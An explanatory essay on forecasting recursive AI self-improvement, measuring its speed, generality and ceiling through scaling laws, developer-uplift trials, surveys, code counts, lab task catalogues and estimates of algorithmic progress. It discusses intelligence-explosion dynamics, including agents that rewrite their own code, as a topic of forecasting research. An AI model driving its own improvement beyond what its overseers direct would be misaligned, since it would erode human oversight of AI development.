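# Forecasting AI self-improvement by its speed, generality and ceiling

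## How AI improves AI research, and the three questions to ask about it

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems in the research that leads to better AI systems. It is already routine at the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models write most of its code while engineers direct and review the work. Some people expect AI self-improvement to bring a useful gain in productivity, and others expect runaway improvement. Much of the disagreement is about three quantities: how much faster AI improves because of the help, how widely the gains apply outside AI research, and how far the gains can go before they stop.

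In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the argument requires each system to build a successor that is better than itself at AI research in particular. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that the explosion need not happen, because if each new idea is harder to find than the one before, better researchers may only just keep pace with the rising difficulty.

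The usual name for the process today is recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a phrase that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, popularised in the 2000s. People use it for very different things, which METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, sorted in a short research note. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from the abilities of models to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account, reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and add that "we are not there yet". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a June 2026 newsletter in which Clark separates this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, where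 the productivity of AI laboratories merely compounds.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the term even more loosely when he described the help that existing AI tools give in building better ones as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that researchers, too, use the same terms for fundamentally different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

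So a claim that RSI has begun could mean that programmers use coding assistants, or that a laboratory no longer needs programmers. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more chips or human researchers. This question is much more precise, but it covers only part of what a forecaster needs to know.

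### The loop, step by step

Training a modern language model has two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, and regards most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for doing tasks well, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant.

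All of this is software, and people can improve every part: the network's design, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, the choice of text, the practice tasks, and the low-level code that keeps the chips busy. One turn of the loop starts when researchers use the current model to help them look for an improvement. They or the model write the code for possible changes, test them on small training runs, compare the results and discard most of the changes. The remaining ones go into the next large run. If that run succeeds, the new model is better at programming and research than the old one, and the laboratory uses it for the next round of changes.

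AI has contributed to AI research in small ways for a decade. Ord mentions AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016, and AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. AI now does a larger share of the work. Anthropic divides building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). In June 2026, it reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing which goals were worth pursuing. People were therefore still involved, mostly in deciding what Claude should work on.

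How long each turn of the loop takes matters as much as how much it gains. Ord calls this the generation time, the time from an improvement in AI to the better AI it helps to build. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, which is the main delay when AI improves software. Turns that rely on changes made after pretraining can be much faster. Fortune describes one example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software, and it rewrites its own code. It takes a test of programming ability, examines the logs of its performance, and changes itself to do better, without waiting three months for a new model to be trained.

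AI can improve hardware as well as software. Davidson and colleagues describe two loops that are slower than the software loop, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. The delays in these two loops range from many months to the years it takes to build a chip factory. In a further loop, better models bring in revenue that buys more computing power. These hardware loops could matter a great deal in the long run, but the three quantities defined below concern software, which can change fastest.

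### Compute, efficiency and loss

AI laboratories use computing power, or compute, in several ways. Training compute is used for the run that produces a model, and experimental compute for the trial runs that show researchers what works. Experiments use much more compute than final training does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Inference compute is used to run finished models, either for customers or as research assistants inside the laboratory. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had risen a hundredfold in six months.

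The distinction matters because the loop needs all three kinds of compute. Inference compute runs the AIs that propose and write the changes, experimental compute tests them, and training compute turns the successful ones into a new model. A laboratory could have a million AI researchers and still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Better software lets the same chips do more. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs a third of the compute the old one did, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

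Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Ten times as many chips running the same software gives ten times the effective compute, and so does software ten times as efficient running on the same chips. Because the two quantities multiply, forecasters usually work in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which can be added. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues used growth rates of 4.2-fold a year for training compute and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. Those are 0.62 and 0.48 orders of magnitude, so effective compute would grow by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year.

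Better algorithms and more chips are not quite interchangeable, although the multiplication treats them as if they were. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic gains have been larger for big training runs than for small ones. Some improvements help only when there is enough compute to use them. In the extreme case, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would eventually get nothing more from better algorithms. Effective compute is still the standard measure in the field, but any figure for algorithmic efficiency applies to a particular scale of training.

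More effective compute first makes a model better at predicting text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has only been pretrained, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. This loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely fragments.

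Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. The standard formula comes from work that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, and Cunningham and colleagues still treat it as the basic model:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. The compute for a training run grows roughly in proportion to N times D. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The term a/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and b/D^β is the penalty for limited data. Researchers estimate E, a, b and the two exponents from actual training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. Both are well below 1, so progress by scale alone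 requires large increases in model size and data. If α is one third, halving the penalty for limited size takes eight times as many parameters.

The formula describes one recipe at a time. A better architecture or better-chosen data changes the constants, so that a smaller N and D give the same L, and the saving in compute is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A drop in loss therefore has at least two possible causes, more compute and better algorithms. This matters when interpreting the loss record that OpenAI has published. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss in that record has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all,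 so it does not measure what a laboratory gains at that stage.

### Speed, generality and ceiling

Speed is how many times faster AI software improves than it would with the same researchers and computing power but no help from AI. At a speed of 1, AI help makes no difference, and at a speed of 5, a laboratory gets five years of software progress in one. That is much more than five times the improvement, because software gains multiply. If software normally improves threefold a year, five years of progress make it 243 times better. Speed differs from uplift, which is the factor by which AI help raises a researcher's output. If researchers produce four times as much but have the same chips for their experiments, software does not improve four times as fast.

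The definition of speed compares a real laboratory with a hypothetical one that has the same staff and chips but no AI. Nobody can observe the second laboratory, so measuring speed always requires estimating how fast it would progress, and most of the difficulty comes from that estimate.

A forecaster also has to distinguish the level of speed from its trend. The level is the multiple at a given moment, and the trend is whether that multiple is rising, steady or falling. AI could make software improve ten times faster and then hold that pace for years, or it could only double the pace at first and then keep raising it. A high level today therefore doesn't show that a speed-up will sustain itself. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI progress may jump when AI takes over the research and then slow back down, if the feedback is too weak to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

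Generality is how widely the gains apply, both across the tasks of AI research and to abilities outside it. Generality within AI research matters because the tasks AI helps with least can become bottlenecks. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step came to need no compute at all, training would still take half as much compute as before.

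Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The self-improvement loop requires only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy barely changed. They acknowledge that this distinction is a simplification, and suspect that the real division is between tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and tasks whose results are not. Anthropic is more hopeful that abilities will transfer, and expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science.

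No single number measures generality. The closest thing to a unit is pass-through, which is how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a given ability, and it can differ between abilities. For general ability, a forecaster could use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks, and state pass-through as ECI points gained per tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency. For long tasks, they could use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Medicine or robotics would need their own measures. When a forecaster ranks gains by importance, "importance" here means how general the gains are beyond AI research, not how large they are.

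The ceiling is how much further software can improve before progress at a given amount of computing power stops. It is measured in orders of magnitude of algorithmic efficiency. Some components have little room left. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have many to go. Davidson and colleagues put the total for software at around 12 orders of magnitude, with large uncertainty.

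The ceiling is a different limit from the term E in the scaling law. E is the part of the prediction loss that no amount of compute can remove. The ceiling is the limit on how much software can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and a laboratory might reach it while its loss was still well above E.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note from Forethought (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), lists five things to find out: how suddenly progress passes from human-driven to AI-driven, how large the initial speed-up is, whether progress accelerates after that, how fast it grows at its peak, and where it plateaus. The initial speed-up and the peak growth rate both measure speed, at different moments. Suddenness and acceleration describe the trend in speed before and after AI takes over the research, respectively. The plateau is the ceiling, although the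 note counts only effective physical limits, and progress could stall well short of those.

Generality is missing from the list. The note draws AI capabilities as a single line on a graph, so it can't show one ability improving faster than another. Economists have tended to include generality in the definition. Cunningham's collection includes Tom Davidson's 2021 threshold for "explosive growth", a rise in gross world product of more than 30% a year. An improvement in algorithms could meet that threshold only if it spread through most of the economy. Two forecasters may therefore disagree about whether an explosion is likely simply because one's definition requires broad gains and the other's does not.

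### A worked example

Suppose software would improve threefold a year without AI help, the figure Cunningham and colleagues also use for algorithmic progress. That is 0.48 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3). At a speed of 5, the rate rises to 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. If the ceiling is 2 orders of magnitude away, meaning software can become at most a hundred times more efficient, software would reach it in 2 ÷ 2.4 years, or 10 months. If the ceiling is 10 orders of magnitude away, software would reach it in a little over 4 years at the same speed.

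The trend changes these results by very different amounts. The table compares three cases that all start at a speed of 5. In the first, the speed stays constant. In the second, it doubles every year, and in the third, it halves every year until the help makes no difference.

| Speed | Time to a ceiling 2 orders away | Time to a ceiling 10 orders away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 4.2 years | 21 years |
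| 5, steady | 10 months | 4.2 years |
| 5, doubling every year | 8 months | 2 years |
| 5, halving every year down to 1 | 15 months | 17.5 years |

Whether the speed-up is growing or fading hardly matters if the ceiling is low, because the gains run out in about a year either way. If the ceiling is high, the gains run out in 2 years with a growing speed-up and in more than 17 with a fading one. Forecasters therefore need to be precise about whether acceleration would sustain itself only if they expect a high ceiling.

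The arithmetic is deliberately crude. It assumes that progress continues at full rate until it stops, whereas Ord and Forethought both expect something more like an S-curve, in which progress slows near the limit. The last stretch would then take longer than the table suggests. The arithmetic also keeps the rate without AI help at threefold a year, although ideas might become harder to find.

A forecast of how much AI will improve, and how fast, leaves open how general the improvement will be. A gain of ten orders of magnitude in four years might carry over to biology, engineering and persuasion, or it might produce models that are superb at mathematics and at optimising code while progress elsewhere stays slow. A hundredfold gain could also be broad or narrow, and one that raised every ability a model has could change life outside the laboratories more than a ten-billionfold gain that mostly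 made training runs cheaper.

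## Measuring speed from the work AI does inside laboratories

One way to estimate speed is to measure how much AI speeds up particular research tasks, weight each task by its share of the research, and then allow for whatever AI does not speed up, including the wait for chips. This measures AI's contribution directly. A programmer who does the same job in half the time with AI has clearly gained from AI, whereas a laboratory's models may improve quickly simply because it bought more chips. However, all three steps need numbers that laboratories rarely publish.

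### Randomised trials

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out what people would have done without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR allowed or forbade AI tools on each task at random, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Those tools are long out of date, but the trial still matters for interpreting surveys because the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

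METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These results correspond to uplift factors of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both are consistent with no effect.

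METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Timing tasks had also become a poor way to measure speed, because people who run several AI agents at once work on something else while they wait.

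*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample and by 12% on the tasks that developers had expected it to speed up most. The missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average, but the data can't show by how much because nobody timed them.

METR has since tried a design that lets every participant use AI and assigns them all the same task. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a trained model further training. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is Fable 5's uplift over Opus 4.6, so a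 forecaster who wants the total uplift from AI still has to estimate what Opus 4.6 adds. One task with a clear numerical goal is also a narrow sample of AI research.

### Surveys, code and spending

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, because respondents only have to imagine working without AI. METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The fourfold figure also appears in the model's system card, Anthropic's document describing the model's abilities and risks.

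Some of the difference may be real, because Anthropic's researchers had early access to an unusually strong model and METR surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than four. However, the question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which excludes work they took on only because AI made it easy.

Anthropic tracks how much code its engineers merge, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The amount merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company thinks even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity,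 because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. The simplest version multiplies two kinds of work together:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If AI does not help with other work, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

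This result depends little on how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work badly, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of their time for everything else. If code replaces other work well, they would spend most of their time on it, so a smaller gain per hour would produce the same eightfold increase. Across a wide range of assumptions, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

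The stability is partly a coincidence, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. At a 45-fold rise they don't cancel, and the same equations give an uplift of anywhere from 3.7 to 12, depending on how well code replaces other work. This makes the third-quarter figure less useful for forecasting than the second-quarter one, even though it is much larger.

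Kwa's calculation also assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a given task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code that is barely useful, such as a web interface they previously managed without. Kwa's central estimate, after weighing these problems, is an uplift of about 2.5.

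| Evidence | What it compares | Uplift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's follow-up trial | Open-source tasks with and without AI | 1.04 to 1.2 | Too low, because developers held back tasks that suit AI |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | Two Claude models on one task | 1.8 | Leaves out the uplift from the older model |
| METR's survey, May 2026 | Respondents' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 | Probably too high, if people still overrate AI's help |
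| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | Respondents' own estimates | About 4 | Too high, by Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's code, second quarter of 2026, as converted by Kwa | Code per engineer against the 2024 level | 2.3 to 2.9 | Too high if code is wordier, too low if AI also helps with other work |

OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of research compute spent on internal coding inference measures how much AI labour the company uses, not what that labour achieves. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. Its current size would be more useful to know than its growth. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company keeps its costs as low as possible, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. If AI inference took 5% of research spending,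 doubling it would raise research effort by only about 3.5%. They found almost no public data on these shares.

### Anthropic's task catalogue

None of these figures covers the whole of AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tries to cover it by estimating how much of its own research and development AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays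 no part, to AL5, where it works alone.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (AL4) means completing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely alone, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The jump from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how quickly Claude's role changed. A task counts only once Claude moves from collaborating to leading, so a modest improvement can push many tasks past that threshold at about the same time. Claude also rates its own role, and using a second copy as the judge doesn't remove errors that both copies share. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor metrics like this one.

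The 26% figure measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the percentages matched the shares of time people spent on each kind of work before AI. If people now spent no time on the work Claude leads and got no help with the rest, they would produce 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. If AI also doubled their speed on the 64% of work where it collaborates, they would produce 2.4 times as much. The speedup therefore depends more on how useful AI is as a collaborator, which the index does not measure, than on the 26% figure.

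The percentages also depend on the weight each category gets. The ideal weight is the time its tasks would take without AI, but a sample from July 2026 reflects the mix of work after AI had changed it.

### Converting uplift to speed

The basic conversion is the formula that programmers call Amdahl's law. If AI helps with a share p of the work and multiplies output there by u, total output rises by a factor of

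1 / ((1 − p) + p/u)

If AI speeds up half the work fourfold, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6 times. Even an infinite speedup on that half would only double the overall speed.

The share p has to be the fraction of working time that the tasks AI speeds up took before AI. In this example, those tasks took half the working day before AI and take 20% of it now. A forecaster who put today's 20% into the formula would get an overall speedup of 1.18 instead of 1.6.

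The formula also assumes that research always needs the two kinds of work in the same proportions. In practice, researchers can do more of whichever kind AI has sped up, for instance by running a quick check in code where they would once have worked the problem out on paper. Kwa's equation allows for this and gives √4, or 2, for the same fourfold uplift on half the work, so the first formula's lower figure is the more cautious estimate.

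Both results are still uplifts, and turning them into speed means allowing for experimental compute.

### Experiments as a second input

How much the supply of chips holds back a laboratory with very productive researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so better researchers can make up for scarce chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra research labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more chips, or nothing from the start if σ is zero.

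The table shows how much total research effort rises when AI multiplies researchers' output and the chips stay fixed, assuming that labour and compute start out equally important.

| σ | Uplift of 1.6 | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 35 |

The value of σ hardly matters at an uplift of 1.6 unless it is close to zero, but at an uplift of 100 it can change the result from a doubling of research effort to a 35-fold increase. A forecaster can therefore estimate today's speed with a rough value of σ, but needs a more precise one to project that speed far ahead.

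Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices from 2014 to 2024 gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and they looked at how far the laboratories shifted towards it in response.

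In the first version, research uses raw compute, and σ comes out at 2.58. Laboratories moved strongly towards compute as it got cheaper, which makes compute and researchers look like good substitutes. The second version counts experiments close to the scale of the largest models. As those models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gains nothing from better researchers, and that AI help leaves speed at 1.

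Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer, and it did so completely. The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. It would not matter if the true ratio were higher or lower than one third, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

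A value of zero also leaves out the possibility that better researchers might learn more from small experiments. If a laboratory can reliably extrapolate from tests at a thousandth of full scale, it can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but hold it constant, so the second version describes AI researchers that are no better at extrapolating than people.

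Laboratories could get better evidence by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The uplift needed to double the pace

Without a reliable σ, forecasters have used rules of thumb. Kwa uses one from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is roughly the uplift raised to the power 0.55 when compute stays fixed. Doubling the speed would then take an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5. When Anthropic's employees were reporting a fourfold uplift, the company estimated that doubling the speed would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40.

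These rules give different speeds for the same uplift. If speed rises as a fixed power of uplift, a fourfold uplift gives a speed of 2.1 under the rule Kwa uses, 1.8 under Redwood's guess and 1.3 under Anthropic's estimate.

Anthropic's later statements make it hard to believe its estimate that a speed of 2 requires an uplift of 40. In April 2026 the company described the speed-up as "well short of" a sustained doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the August report put the central estimate just below 2, although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. If a speed of 2 required an uplift of 40, uplift at Anthropic would have had to rise almost tenfold in four months. It is more likely that the estimate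 of 40 was too pessimistic.

Without that conversion, an uplift between 2 and 4 implies a speed of roughly 1.3 to 2.1. Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 gives about 1.5 to 1.7. These figures are for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. They would be higher now if the later growth in code reflects real gains.

### Errors in each direction

The error most likely to inflate such an estimate is counting work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But the company would never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of research. People may also spend more time on code than is useful because AI has made coding fun. Kwa expects this problem to grow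 as uplift grows, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor, so it distorts the level of the code figures more than their trend.

Estimates will also be too high if they ignore the chips that AI agents use. With total compute held fixed, chips running coding agents can't run experiments. Under the rule Kwa uses, moving a tenth of experimental compute to agents would slow research by about 5%, and the loss grows as agents take a larger share. Estimates that simply count copies of an AI researcher will be too high as well, because a thousand copies working side by side duplicate some of each other's work and so achieve less than one working a thousand times faster.

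The main error that makes uplift estimates too low is assuming that AI helps only with code. Researchers also use it to plan experiments, interpret results and write them up. If AI made that other work just 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's uplift figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

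## Measuring speed from the models that result

If AI makes research faster, a laboratory's models should improve faster too. Measuring the models avoids most of the problems with surveys and code counts, because it doesn't depend on how researchers spent their time or whether they remember it correctly. But models also improve because laboratories buy more chips, gather better data and finish projects that were late, so it is hard to attribute faster progress to AI. A forecaster has to know the normal rate of progress, notice when it changes, and work out whether AI caused the change.

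### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers collect models from different years, record the size, training data and loss of each, and fit one scaling law to all of them. A simple version adds time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + a/(N·e^(gt))^α + b/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since the first model. The growth rate g measures how quickly each parameter becomes more useful, and h measures how quickly each token of data does. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the compute needed for a given loss shrinks by a factor of about e^(g+h) every year. This method attributes all the improvement that size and data do not explain to algorithms.

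Ho and colleagues used this approach on hundreds of models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.83-fold a year. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, which averages 2.5-fold a year over eleven years, so the paper's own results give two different rates. It is also hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, because newer models are usually bigger. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten, which would leave about twofold a year.

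Later estimates for the whole software stack, including reinforcement learning and everything else done after pretraining, put the gain at 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Progress can also be measured by the inference compute that models need to reach a fixed benchmark score. This compute has fallen by 1.17 log points a year, or about 3.2-fold (e^1.17).

These figures differ mainly because they measure different things. An estimate based on pretraining loss leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long stretch of text before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to such models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute. A whole-stack estimate that covers the years of that shift will be high, and will be too high for later years if the gain was a one-off. Inference compute can fall without any gain in training efficiency, such as when a lab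 trains a small model for longer so that it needs less compute to run.

The measured speed also depends on which laboratories are compared, since the best methods are often secret. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small AI developer, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. If training efficiency triples each year, that gap between two laboratories working at the same time equals about three and a half years of progress.

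### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They describe the gain from a new algorithm as a function, f(C). If the old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). Most forecasts treat f as a constant.

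They started with ablations, experiments in which researchers undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They trained a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with older versions of its activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimiser. Most of the newer versions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, these improvements and the move to transformers from LSTMs, an earlier design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

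For the changes they could not test themselves, published estimates give further factors: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into fragments). The total, including the changes they did test, is about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing progress seems to appear only in larger runs. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Undoing the improvements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed how it scaled, so its growing advantage comes from the basic design. The Chinchilla work produced a second gain that grows with scale by correcting earlier advice that led developers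 to train models on too little data for their size.

At the compute of a large 2023 training run, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together they multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. These figures are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to runs that used many thousands of times more compute. A small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change them a lot, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

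The yearly rate also depends on which old algorithm a forecaster compares against. Take a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the LSTM shows exponential progress even though the algorithm never changes.

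| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to the largest runs | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores, in small runs | 1.9-fold |
| Whole-stack estimates | Ability after all training | 3.5-fold and 10-fold |
| Inference compute | Benchmark score | 3.2-fold |

The small-run figure in the table comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which paired each year's public model recipe with each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations of training compute, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Better models alone contributed only about 1.24-fold a year.

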